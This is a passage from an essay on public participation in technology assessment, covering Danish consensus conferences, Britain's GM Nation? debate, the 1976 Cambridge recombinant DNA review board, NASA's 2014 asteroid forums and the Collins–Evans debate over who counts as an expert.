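Between 1987 and 2011 the Board held more than 20 consensus conferences, according to Participedia. In November 2011 Danish politicians decided to abolish the Board as a public body and end its annual subsidy. The law that had established it lapsed in 2012, and that June its staff continued the work as a private foundation. In 2023 the foundation merged with DeltagerDanmark, an organisation that helped municipalities involve residents in climate projects. The Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* put the combined staff at 65. The merged organisation has been called Democracy X since 2024, according to *Denmark* by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. The old Board was a full member of EPTA, and Democracy X is an associate member.

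Democracy X still specialises in public participation and often works with members of the Danish parliament. But in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *DEMOCRACY X*, it describes itself as a non-profit foundation that needs others to finance its services. The old Board could choose a topic because it mattered to the public, whereas a foundation that depends on paying clients can usually hold a panel only where a client wants one. Companies and ministries have little reason to pay for awkward questions about their own plans.

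### GM Nation?

British supermarkets had removed most GM ingredients from their own products by 2000, after several years of public anger. The government had not yet decided whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. On the advice of its biotechnology commission, it agreed to hold a national debate, with separate studies of the science and of the costs and benefits. An independent steering board under Malcolm Grant, the commission's chairman, ran the debate and called it *GM Nation?*.

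The board had to press for more money and time. According to an Open University programme, the organisers thought the government's first budget and timetable inadequate, and the government then doubled the budget and allowed more time. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until June 2003, called the exercise "parsimonious" and said that the government did not want too many people involved. He was a critic of GM crops and had just lost his job, which may have influenced his view, but the doubling of the budget suggests that the first offer was too low.

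The debate ran for about six weeks in June and July 2003. Anyone could organise a meeting, using a booklet and a video to start the discussion. McCarthy (2003), in *GM crops?*, counted 675 meetings, while the Open University gives estimates of 400 to 700. Coghlan, in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reports that at least 8,000 people attended. About 37,000 people filled in a questionnaire, either in the booklet or on the website.

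The steering board knew that such people might not be typical, so it also recruited 77 people into ten small groups, excluding anyone who knew much about GM crops or had been involved in the dispute. Each group met twice. These groups were the part of the debate most like a consensus conference, though their members did not choose experts or write a report.

In September 2003 the steering board published seven main findings. The first was that people were generally uneasy about GM, as FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reported. They doubted that GM food was safe and worried about wider social and political matters, including who controlled the technology. More than half of those who returned the questionnaire said nobody should ever grow GM crops in Britain, and only 2 per cent were happy to eat GM food, according to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*. The board also reported that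 people mistrusted the government and biotechnology companies and wanted more research.

It also claimed that people's attitudes hardened as they learned more. Times Higher Education reported this under the headline *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. If this is true, it counts against the deficit model, but the evidence is thin. Only the 77 people in the recruited groups gave their views before and after, and there were no comparison groups that met twice without discussing GM. Newspapers were covering the dispute throughout those weeks, and some members may have changed their minds because of what they read there.

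### The self-selected and the recruited

University researchers who evaluated the debate independently commissioned the polling company MORI to interview a cross-section of 1,363 people at home, starting the day after the debate ended. Only 36 per cent were opposed to GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The questionnaire and the survey asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the people who joined the debate were clearly more hostile to GM than the general population.

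It does not take much self-selection to produce such a gap. Suppose that 36 per cent of the public are opposed, and that opponents are *k* times as likely as other people to return a form. The proportion of opponents among the forms will be

0.36*k* / (0.36*k* + 0.64)

When *k* is 1 this is 36 per cent, and when *k* is 2.1 it is about 54 per cent. So opponents needed to be only about twice as likely as others to take part for a minority to look like a majority. The real ratio was probably higher, because saying that nobody should ever grow GM crops is a stronger view than opposing GM food. The 37,000 forms came from fewer than one adult in 1,000, but ten times as many from the same sort of people would have given the same wrong answer and made it look more reliable.

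Most people in the survey were ambivalent about GM crops. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85 per cent thought that too little was known about the long-term effects on health, and 79 per cent wanted regulators separate from the government. But 44 per cent saw possible benefits for the environment, and 56 per cent saw them for people in developing countries. An open meeting is a poor way to discover this ambivalence, because people who are unsure seldom attend.

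Surveys have the opposite weakness, because they may record opinions that people form on the spot about a subject they have never considered. The recruited groups were the best way to learn what ordinary people think once they have considered the matter, but the board made them the smallest part of the exercise. One of the evaluators told FoodNavigator that such debates need careful design, more time and a little more money, provided the organisers spend the money well.

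### Evaluating participation

In 2000 the psychologists Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed nine criteria for judging public participation, and Rowe later helped evaluate *GM Nation?*. The table applies the criteria to the two procedures.

| Criterion | Danish consensus conference | *GM Nation?* |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | About 15 volunteers, chosen for a mix of backgrounds | Self-selected, apart from 77 recruited people |
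| Independence | Run by a statutory body with a mixed steering committee | Run by an independent board, but ministers controlled its budget |
| Early involvement | Before parliament decided | Before commercial planting, but after years of dispute |
| Influence on policy | No duty on parliament to respond | Government promised a response |
| Transparency | Public hearings, private deliberation | Open meetings and a published report |
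| Access to resources | Background papers and experts to question | A booklet and a video, with experts at only some meetings |
| Clear task | A limited topic and the panel's own questions | The whole subject of GM crops and food |
| Structured decision-making | Trained facilitator and a joint report | Little structure at most meetings |
| Cost-effectiveness | Low total cost but few people reached | Higher total cost and many thousands reached |

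The Danish method does better on most of these, but not on the number of people it reaches. All nine criteria concern whether the public will accept the procedure and whether the organisers ran it well, not whether the participants were right. A panel could satisfy all nine and still overlook a serious hazard, or alarm the country about something harmless. The criteria fit Fiorino's normative and instrumental reasons for participation well. To test his substantive reason, that participation improves decisions, evaluators would also have to list the hazards and questions a panel raised, find out which the official assessors had already considered, and check years later which had turned out to matter.

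### What the panels noticed

A rough check of this kind is possible for GM crops. The government's scientific review published its first report on 21 July 2003, three days after the public debate closed, so the participants could not use it. The reviewers judged that GM foods on sale posed very little risk to health. Some GM crops survive weedkillers that kill the other plants around them, and the reviewers thought the main environmental risk was that this might leave too few weeds for insects and birds to feed on.

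Researchers tested this directly in field trials, splitting each field between an ordinary crop and a herbicide-tolerant GM crop. The results, published in October 2003, showed that GM sugar beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds and attracted fewer bees and butterflies than the ordinary crops. GM maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize, which farmers sprayed with more persistent chemicals. In March 2004 the government said it would oppose growing the beet and rape but accept the maize on certain conditions. The company that made the maize then withdrew it. The government based its decisions about particular crops on the trials, although public hostility had helped delay commercial planting while they ran.

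The concern about weeds and birds came from conservation scientists, including English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, which in 1998 had called for a delay. The 1999 Danish panel came close to raising it when it asked how much herbicide farmers would spray on GM crops and recommended the lowest possible dose. But its report did not mention that wildlife might go hungry because the herbicide killed too many weeds, even though the panel had questioned 13 experts, two of them from environmental groups.

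This is unsurprising, because the Danish method keeps out most of the people who could supply new facts. The Board excluded anyone with significant knowledge of the topic, and even a random panel would rarely include someone with the relevant experience. When nearly 10,000 hill farms came under restriction in 1986, Britain had about 44 million adults. If each farm had one experienced farmer, the chance that a random panel of 14 would include any of them was about 14 × 10,000 / 44,000,000, or 1 in 300. An assessor who needs to know how sheep graze should ask Cumbrian farmers rather than a random panel.

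A lay panel is good at drawing out what experts already know but have not been asked to say in public. At a 1992 conference on genetically engineered animals, the panel warned that altered animals might displace wild species if they escaped, but saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in a fenced field. It also worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals as mere objects. Biologists already knew about the risk of escape, but probably few of them thought it was their job to consider the moral status of a patented cow. The panel's report covered both issues, which members of parliament had reason to care about.

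Even here, the commercial response was partly about values. Sclove reports that the Danish company Novo Nordisk re-examined its research strategy after a consensus conference criticised designing animals to endure factory farming but supported gene technology for treating incurable diseases. The company already knew what its research might do to animals, but it could learn from the panel which of these effects the public would refuse to accept.

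## Citizen panels on gene splicing and asteroids

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked nine residents whether Harvard University could safely combine genes from different species in a laboratory there. In 2014 NASA asked people in two cities how to protect the Earth from asteroids. Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who knew sheep, and the AIDS activists, who knew how patients behave in trials, nobody on these panels had experience of the hazard, and the specialists had very little. The Cambridge panel recommended safety rules stricter than the federal ones, taking most of the additions from other people's reports. From its forums, NASA mainly learned what people thought of options it already had.

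### Harvard's proposed laboratory

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different organisms. In the 1970s they usually put it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that copies the foreign genes each time it divides. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, some biologists feared that a laboratory worker might swallow bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, and that the bacteria might settle there, spread to other people and cause cancer. Nobody knew whether this could happen.

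In 1974 leading biologists agreed to postpone the experiments that worried them most. According to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), 155 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and decided that work could resume under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, published its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

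The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. Biological containment meant using bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory. In the EK2 category, no more than one escaped cell in 100 million should be able to perpetuate the foreign DNA. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so spilling one would leave at most about 10,000 survivors. Whether they could hurt anyone depended on the genes they carried, and nobody had measured that risk.

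Harvard planned to use $500,000 from the NIH to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory. As Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the university advertised a public meeting about the construction in a local newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Harvard's own biologists were divided. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the laboratory might catch something, and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, also objected. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a day-care centre.

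The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper article in June 1976. He had quarrelled with Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called two public hearings. In MIT's film of them, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations. After the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by another three. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the moratorium applied only to P3 and P4 experiments, but Scheffler and Leber describe it as covering all recombinant DNA work.

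### The residents on the board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan wrote that he had not wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral people, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had not wanted a panel of biologists either, because they were the ones in dispute and few of them had an open mind.

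Sullivan chose the city's health commissioner and eight others: a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a public health nurse who was also a social worker, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor, a former councillor who had chaired the health committee, a woman active in a neighbourhood committee and a family charity, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at nearby Tufts University. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so the board was not quite as neutral as Sullivan had intended.

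The panel was not entirely lay either. None of its members did laboratory research, but the infectious disease doctor probably knew more than most molecular biologists about how bacteria pass from person to person, which was a large part of the question.

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The board could hire consultants, with his approval, and ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, deliberated for another 25 hours, and reached a unanimous conclusion. By comparison, a Danish panel had two weekends and four days.

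The board called itself a citizens' court, and over five months it cross-examined scientists from both sides. People with no training in biology can do this usefully. For example, if one witness said that weakened bacteria would die in a sewer, a member could ask an opponent why they might survive, then put that answer to the first witness. After a few rounds, it would be clearer which claims rested on measurements and which on a scientist's opinion.

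The members could inspect a floor plan, read the accident procedures and find out who would enforce the rules, but they still had to take a great deal on trust. They could not check whether a strain had been weakened as much as the NIH certified, or what tumour virus genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

Scheffler writes that the research had to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". The board can't have applied this standard strictly, or it would have recommended a ban. *One city's concern*, an Economist article from February 1977, reported that the board recommended letting the research go ahead even though it found that neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known. The board decided that extra precautions could make up for some of the missing knowledge.

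### What the board added to the federal rules

On 7 February 1977 the council made the board's recommendations law. The table compares the federal guidelines with the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977).

| Subject | Federal guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Researchers with NIH support | Everyone in the city |
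| Training | The lead scientist trains the staff | Compulsory training, and a written manual for a city committee to review |
| University safety committee | Members from several disciplines | Also a technicians' representative and a community member |
| Bacteria used in P3 laboratories | Depends on the experiment | EK2 or weaker |
| More hazardous work | Allowed in P4 laboratories | Banned |
| Testing the bacteria | No general rule on antibiotic resistance | Screening for purity and tests for resistance to common antibiotics |
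| Workers' health | Reports of serious illness go to the NIH | Reports of unusual illness go to the city, and employers try to monitor workers' gut bacteria |
| Experiments the NIH later judges safer | Researchers may use the lower containment level | The city committee must approve this first |
| Penalty | Loss of the grant | $200 a day and possible closure |

Each addition dealt with a way containment might fail. The bacteria often carried antibiotic resistance markers, like those that worried the Danish panel in 1999, so if one did make someone ill, doctors would have fewer drugs to treat it with. Checking workers' gut bacteria could reveal an escape before anyone fell ill.

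The seat for technicians made use of their experience in the laboratory. In the spring of 1976 the MIT branch of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to poor training, a shortage of clean places to eat, and the lack of a system for enforcing safety rules. A laboratory's P3 rating is based on the assumption that people follow the procedures, much as the British pesticides committee assumed that farmworkers wore gloves. The board's members had never worked in such a laboratory, but they could make sure that someone who did had a say.

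According to The Harvard Crimson, the board took its extra rules from the reports of other groups that had studied the research. Its contribution was to select precautions that specialists had already thought of and get the city to enforce them. In 1978 the NIH required that outsiders make up at least a fifth of every university safety committee. I have found no evidence that Cambridge caused the change, but the board had picked a rule that federal officials later thought sensible.

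Vellucci wanted a complete ban. When the ban failed, he voted for the ordinance and filed an affidavit recording his opposition, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Councillor Barbara Ackermann argued that scientists who could not do the research in their laboratories would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Few people could have built a P3 laboratory in a basement, but she was right that researchers could move elsewhere.

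### How the hazard looked later

The evidence soon became much more reassuring. Specialists in infectious disease concluded that K12, the commonly used strain of *E. coli*, could not colonise a normal human gut, and that a piece of foreign DNA would not turn it into an epidemic germ. An overflow crowd attended an NIH meeting that December about relaxing the guidelines (Carlson and Goldhaber 1977, *Recombinant DNA*). According to Leber, by the time Harvard finished its laboratory, the NIH had relaxed the guidelines so far that nobody ever used it for P3 work. Researchers worldwide have since made millions of recombinant bacteria, with no demonstrated harm to public health of the kind critics feared.

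In the most direct test, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH and their colleagues put genes from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into bacteria. They reported in 1979 that mice did not become infected when they swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them. The team had worked in a P4 laboratory in Maryland because the guidelines classed the experiment as highly hazardous. The Cambridge ordinance would have banned the experiment, which shows that a rule against the most dangerous-looking experiments can also block tests of whether the danger is real.

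The precautions held back some research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that he could not do experiments the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space elsewhere, and Walter Gilbert took gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre. But the board decided in 1976, before anyone had done the polyoma experiment, and it let most of the research continue. It was more cautious than turned out to be necessary, but much less cautious than Vellucci.

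### Depending on experts who disagree

The board might have done much worse if the experts had agreed. Wald, Hubbard and their allies knew which questions would embarrass the laboratory's supporters, and without them, board members such as a nurse and an engineer might not have known what to ask. According to The Harvard Crimson, both Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who took the opposite view, praised the board's work. Their praise suggests that both sides had a fair hearing, but it isn't evidence that the extra rules made anyone safer.

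Instead of waiting for a public quarrel, Sullivan's board could in principle have paid a consultant to look for weaknesses. But the consultant would need to know the subject and be independent enough to use that knowledge, and such people may be hard to find if all the experts work for the same few institutions.

Public disagreement can also mislead. If a panel gives each side equal time, a danger that most of the relevant specialists think is small can seem as likely as not. In Cambridge, the witnesses on both sides included many molecular biologists, but the reassurance that mattered came mainly from people who studied infections. A panel that takes a middle position between two groups of experts may therefore be relying on the wrong experts.

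### Wooden sewers

The board came closer to finding something new when it met again in 1980. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, wanted to open a laboratory in East Cambridge. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and Krimsky wanted the city to have the laboratory's wastewater monitored. The inquiry found that many homes and businesses nearby relied on wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would drain into these pipes. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it.

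In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous, and there is no evidence that they harmed anyone. But if the culture held a billion bacteria per millilitre and only one in 100 million could survive, about 190,000 of the bacteria in those five gallons (19 litres) could still survive. The condition of the pipes therefore matters more for a spill this large than for a spilt test tube.

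Old sewers, like the grass on a Cumbrian fell, are a local condition. Residents could know that their basements leaked without understanding gene splicing, and a molecular biologist had no particular reason to know it. The discovery showed that escaped bacteria could reach people's homes, though not that the bacteria were harmful. The same route into homes matters for anything else a laboratory might pour down the drain.

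Biogen came to prefer Cambridge's strict rules to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had followed Cambridge in regulating recombinant DNA. Scheffler argues that such rules helped the industry by making its surroundings predictable. They may have helped, but Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so it would probably have put up with some inconvenience. The city's current code, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), still requires researchers to follow the NIH guidelines.

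Leber warns that later writers have turned the Cambridge episode into a myth about public participation. Some of those writers had taken part in the episode, including Krimsky, who wrote one of its main histories. The ordinance and the council's votes are well documented, but the claim that the board was a model for others comes partly from people who took part.

### NASA asks the public about asteroids

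In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Nobody alive had seen a much larger one strike. NASA was then starting its Asteroid Initiative, which aimed to find dangerous asteroids and to bring an asteroid, or part of one, into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study. NASA's budget for finding and tracking near-Earth asteroids and comets rose from about $20 million in 2012 to $40 million in 2014, according to Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its asteroid initiative*.

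NASA's request for ideas was mostly technical, but its sixth part invited proposals for public participation. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, that part was included because a team inside the agency had lobbied for it. Torres and Fowler, in *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward*, describe how such officials tied the new idea to existing policy to make it seem less radical. The forums therefore began with officials who already wanted them, whereas the residents of Cambridge had forced their way into Harvard's plans.

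ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and think tanks, ran the forums. CSPO's *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA's Asteroid Initiative* describes a plan for one-day meetings in Boston and Phoenix and a six-week online forum. Participants in each meeting were to match the region's population in traits such as age and background. Fewer than 200 people attended the two meetings in November 2014. Like the recruited groups in *GM Nation?*, they were less likely to be partisans than people who attend open meetings.

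The participants discussed how to detect asteroids, what to do about one heading for the Earth, the mission to the Moon, and later journeys to Mars. An asteroid on a collision course leaves a choice between evacuating the area and deflecting the object. A spacecraft could hit it, fly alongside and tug it very gently with its own gravity, or set off a nuclear explosion nearby. The right choice depends on how much warning there is. To miss the Earth, an asteroid aimed at its centre must shift by roughly one Earth radius, 6,400 kilometres. If *t* is the warning time, the necessary change in speed is about

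6,400 km / *t*

Dividing Earth's radius by the warning time gives a rough estimate of how much an asteroid's speed must change for it to miss, which is about 2 centimetres per second with ten years' warning and 20 with one year. The real calculation has to follow the asteroid's orbit, which usually makes the required change somewhat smaller. Anyone can follow this sum, see why early detection matters, and judge whether it is worth the money.

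Participants could not check the rest in a day, so they had to rely on specialists for how many dangerous asteroids remained undiscovered, how an asteroid would respond to being struck, and what each mission would cost. Durán and Pirtle (2020), in *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment*, ask how well informed citizens should be before officials use their views. They accept that everyone has a moral claim to a voice, but note that the organisers still have to decide how much background information and time to provide. The Cambridge board spent about 100 hours on one proposed kind of research, while the forums spent a day on four large subjects. A day may be enough to find out which outcomes people care about, a question that also arises in deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable, but it is too short to look for mistakes in the engineering.

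### Choosing between NASA's options

NASA was considering two designs for the Moon mission. In Option A, a spacecraft would put a whole small asteroid in a bag. In Option B, it would pick a boulder off a larger asteroid and could also test the gravity method of deflection. In March 2015 NASA chose Option B, saying it would cost about $100 million more but would test more of the technology needed for Mars.

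In *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, ECAST reports collecting people's reasons as well as their preferences. This is more useful than a vote alone, because an engineer can respond to a reason. But NASA's managers had technical grounds for Option B, so even a large majority for it in Boston and Phoenix would not show that the forums had influenced their choice. The managers could have tested for that influence by writing down their provisional choice before they saw the results, and then recording what changed.

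Choosing between two designs also leaves out whether to fly the mission at all. That autumn Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, argued in *Nature* that NASA should drop it and search for asteroids instead. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had raised the wider problem that a technique for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Participants comparing the two designs are unlikely to consider these issues unless someone puts them on the agenda.

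The Cambridge board partly avoided this trap. Harvard wanted to follow the federal guidelines and Vellucci wanted a ban, and the board chose neither. It could do so because Sullivan had given it a question rather than a list of answers, along with the power to call for documents. The council was also willing to make the board's conditions binding. But the board's question was also narrow, and it treated the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its job.

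NASA cancelled the Moon mission in 2017 after the White House proposed ending its funding. In September 2022 the agency tested another of the deflection methods by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. NASA's minimum for success was a 73-second change in how long each orbit took, and the impact shortened it by about 33 minutes. Neither the people at the forums nor the specialists could have given that figure before the test.

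## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the people in the earlier cases made claims that evidence could confirm or refute, but the people at NASA's forums made none that the DART impact could test. The table sorts the cases by the kinds of contribution described at the start: facts about local conditions, early reports of harm, criticism of a study's design, and judgements about which harms matter and how much risk to accept.

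| Case | Who took part | Contribution | Were they right? | What settled it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbria, 1986 | Hill farmers | Local facts, criticism of a field trial | Yes about sheep and grass, probably not about Sellafield as the main source | Even a sceptic accepted the point about fences, and the pattern of contamination counted against Sellafield | Some local scientists began working with farmers |
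| 2,4,5-T, 1980 | Farmworkers' union | Local facts, early reports of harm | Probably about working conditions, unproven about miscarriages | Later reviews found little support for the miscarriages, and nobody measured the working conditions | Almost nothing at the time |
| Woburn, 1979–97 | Families, with Harvard statisticians | Early reports of harm | Yes about the cluster, unproven about the wells | State case counts and a second state study | State investigations and a legal settlement |
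| Flint, 2014–15 | Residents, with an engineer | Early reports of harm, criticism of the city's testing | Yes about lead | Tests in 252 homes and children's blood records | The city went back to Detroit's water |
| AIDS trials, 1987–92 | Activists | Local facts about patients, criticism of trial design, judgements | Yes about entry rules, no (as most later agreed) about placebos | Debate with statisticians, and later trials | Wider entry rules and seats on committees |
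| MMR, from 1998 | Parents | Early reports of harm | No | Studies of 1.2 million Danish children | Vaccination fell |
| Danish GM panel, 1999 | 14 volunteers | Judgements, a doubt about small fields | Few factual claims to test | Nothing | Some later policies resembled its advice |
| *GM Nation?*, 2003 | Thousands of volunteers and 77 recruits | Judgements | Volunteers were a poor guide to public opinion | A survey of 1,363 people | No clear effect on particular crops |
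| Cambridge, 1976–80 | Nine residents | Judgements, local facts about sewers | More cautious than necessary | Later experiments | A city ordinance |
| NASA forums, 2014 | Fewer than 200 recruits | Judgements | No factual claim to test | Nothing | No clear effect |

Outsiders were most reliable about local conditions. The farmers knew how sheep graze, the farmworkers knew about torn gloves, and the activists knew that patients broke the rules of drug trials. Their early reports of harm were much less reliable. In four of the cases, people believed that something was making them or their families ill, but the evidence clearly confirmed the danger only in Flint.

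These rows do not give a success rate, because most of the cases became famous for being striking. Collins and colleagues say they chose mostly well-known cases because these have become iconic in their field. They think outsiders who really become part of the scientific process are probably rare. Suppose 1,000 groups complain of a hazard and 50 are right. If scholars write about ten of those 50 and ten of the other 950, the outsiders will be right in half of the published cases, although only 5 per cent of all the groups were right. Case studies also tend to leave out small successes, such as a leak that a manager fixed the same day a worker reported it.

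To find out how often complaints are right, researchers would have to follow every complaint a regulator received in a given year to its conclusion. A low rate would not be a reason to ignore complaints. If it costs £1,000 to check a complaint and £1 million to miss a real hazard, checking pays as long as more than one complaint in 1,000 is right.

### The problem of extension

From the 1970s, sociologists showed that scientists settle their disputes partly through ordinary persuasion and social judgement. Many concluded that certified scientists should not have a monopoly on technical decisions. Collins and Evans agreed, but objected that nobody had said where participation should stop. They called this the problem of extension, and worried that without any line between experts and the public, there would be no grounds for giving one person's technical opinion more weight than another's.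 They also admitted that the opposite problem, qualified experts making decisions in secret, was usually more pressing in practice.

They proposed dividing a decision into a technical part and a political part. Only people with relevant specialist skill, certified or not, take part in the technical judgement, but everyone may take part in the political one, as a citizen or stakeholder. This takes authority away from many scientists as well as from the public.

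Collins and colleagues later used South Africa to show what can happen when people without the relevant skill make the technical judgement. President Thabo Mbeki's government declined to distribute antiretroviral drugs, which suppress HIV, during a growing AIDS epidemic. Mbeki claimed research had shown the drugs to be unsafe and ineffective. Critics of the drugs still made this case online but could no longer publish it in regular scientific journals. Babies were born with HIV infections that the drugs could have prevented.

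Mbeki could have avoided this mistake without learning virology if he had recognised which scientists to believe, an ability Collins and Evans call discrimination. People without scientific training can ask whether a source has been reliable before, whether its claims are consistent, and whether they are suspiciously self-serving. But discrimination can mislead, as it probably misled many Cumbrian farmers about the main source of the caesium.

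Cumbria is one of Collins and Evans's own examples, but it shows a difficulty with their rule. In June 1986 an official who wanted to consult the relevant experts needed to know that the problem came from the chemistry of peat. To anyone who didn't know that, radiation scientists looked like the right people to ask. Commentators had already objected that nobody can tell who the experts are until a dispute is over. Collins and Evans answered that politicians have to choose their experts sooner, because political decisions cannot wait for scientists to agree. That is true, but it makes the rule only as good as the first guess about which skills are relevant. Officials can reduce the risk of a wrong guess by consulting more fields than seem necessary.

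Woburn is difficult for a different reason. Anne Anderson had no specialist skill. She knew that several children nearby had leukaemia, as any attentive neighbour could have, and the state had no figures on new cancer cases. Collins and Evans could fairly say that she supplied evidence and epidemiologists then judged it. But reporting a harm that nobody is counting is one of the most useful things an outsider can do for hazard identification, and a theory of expertise does little to explain it.

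### Who defines the question

Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, and Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, replied that Collins and Evans had taken for granted who defines the question. If officials ask only whether a nuclear power station is safe, they can assemble the right safety experts and never consider whether the country needs the station.

Wynne developed the argument in 2008. By his account, Collins and Evans held that parliament had already democratically settled every question about nuclear power except its safety, a view he called absurd. He also argued that officials cannot settle the values first and leave the facts to experts, because values affect which facts are worth having. For example, someone who prioritizes long-term sustainability may want a broad study of a whole environment, even if it is less precise than a laboratory experiment.

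In Wynne's summary, Darrin Durant, another scholar of science and the public, accused him of breaking down one barrier between experts and the public only to build another, in which ordinary people constantly question their own assumptions and experts never do. Wynne answered that this difference comes from power, not from any fixed quality of either group, because powerful institutions can push their contradictions on to other people, while those with less power have to live with their own. He gave the example of a farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield. The farmer's friends further away blamed the plant for the contamination, but agreeing with them risked undermining an employer on which his family and neighbours depended. The farmer described this conflict openly to Wynne, which shows that a person in a weak position can be thoughtful about it, but one farmer is little evidence for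 a general rule.

Wynne also denied having claimed that the public knows better than scientists. He claimed that people know more than scientists suppose, and know some relevant things better than scientists do. In his view, every citizen is qualified to help decide which questions matter, but not to settle the technical answers. This position is closer to that of Collins and Evans than the tone of the dispute suggests. They mainly disagree about whether choosing the questions can be separated from the technical work. The Hanford case supports Wynne, because the working group members' wishes for the land determined which exposures the scientists had to study.

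His argument is less useful for MMR, where the parents' main question was factual and officials had not forced it on them. It supports their right to raise the question but offers no way to judge when the evidence has answered it.

*GM Nation?* raises the problem of whose questions count as the public's. The volunteers and the survey respondents all had a right to be heard as citizens, but their views differed, and Wynne's principle gives officials no way to choose between them.

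### Virtual diversity

Collins and colleagues returned to the problem in 2024 and proposed "virtual diversity", in which scientists learn the language of experienced outsiders and bring those outsiders' knowledge into science. They support a more diverse scientific profession as a matter of justice, but doubt that diversity would usually supply the missing knowledge. Hill farmers, for example, are so few that hardly any research team would include one, even if scientists came from every occupation in proportion to its size.

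They see exceptions where the missing viewpoint is widely shared. Early primatologists were men who concentrated on aggression and on species that males dominate. When women entered the field, they studied other species and paid more attention to females, which undermined the claim that male dominance was the natural pattern. Women are half the population, so recruiting them brought in the missing perspective.

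For rarer skills, a few scientists would spend long periods with the group as ambassadors. The group must have a rich language for discussing its skill and be willing to include them in its social life. The ambassadors must have the time and money to stay and be able to go home afterwards. In Siribinha, a fishing village in north-eastern Brazil, a team of natural and social scientists learned from the fishers when the local fish spawned. The official closed season fell at the wrong time for that place. According to Collins and colleagues, changing it helped both the fishers and the fish. Fishers have an interest in when they may fish, so it matters that biologists can check a spawning date independently.

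Collins and colleagues also describe an "imitation game" that tests whether someone has mastered a group's language. An outsider and a real member answer questions from a fluent member, who tries to tell which is which. Collins and colleagues present the game as a test of whether a set of people forms a group with its own language, but an agency could adapt it to test its translators. A toxicologist who could pass for a farmworker would have learned a good deal about spraying. If the agency held the test before the investigation, nobody could excuse a later failure by saying that the scientist had never been a proper translator, as the defenders of virtual diversity did over Flint.

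The AIDS trials are a hard case for the proposal because the most valuable information was that patients were cheating. Patients who told a researcher that they were secretly taking other medicines could lose their place in the trial. They were more likely to tell fellow patients and activists, who could then tell the researchers without naming anyone. Collins and colleagues treat the activists as a rare case of outsiders joining a science completely, and argue that the activists succeeded because they learned enough to propose workable trials. Collins and colleagues accept that protest may have first made scientists take the activists' claims seriously.

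No group in Cambridge had years of experience with escaped recombinant bacteria, from which scientists could have learned. Laboratory technicians came closest. They knew how people behave in laboratories but not what the bacteria would do outside.

Shobita Parthasarathy, one of four critics who responded in 2025, argued that scientists acting as translators tend to misjudge how urgent people's problems are and to undervalue what non-scientists contribute. She wanted researchers to involve non-scientists throughout an investigation, and she argued that virtual diversity would erase the emotion and urgency that affected communities bring. Collins and colleagues replied that setting emotion aside is part of what makes work scientific, and that "commitment must be cooled". That is good advice for judging whether a drug works. But in the AIDS trials, the patients' urgency mattered to the design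 because it explained why they broke the rules, and a translator who left it out would have produced a worse trial.

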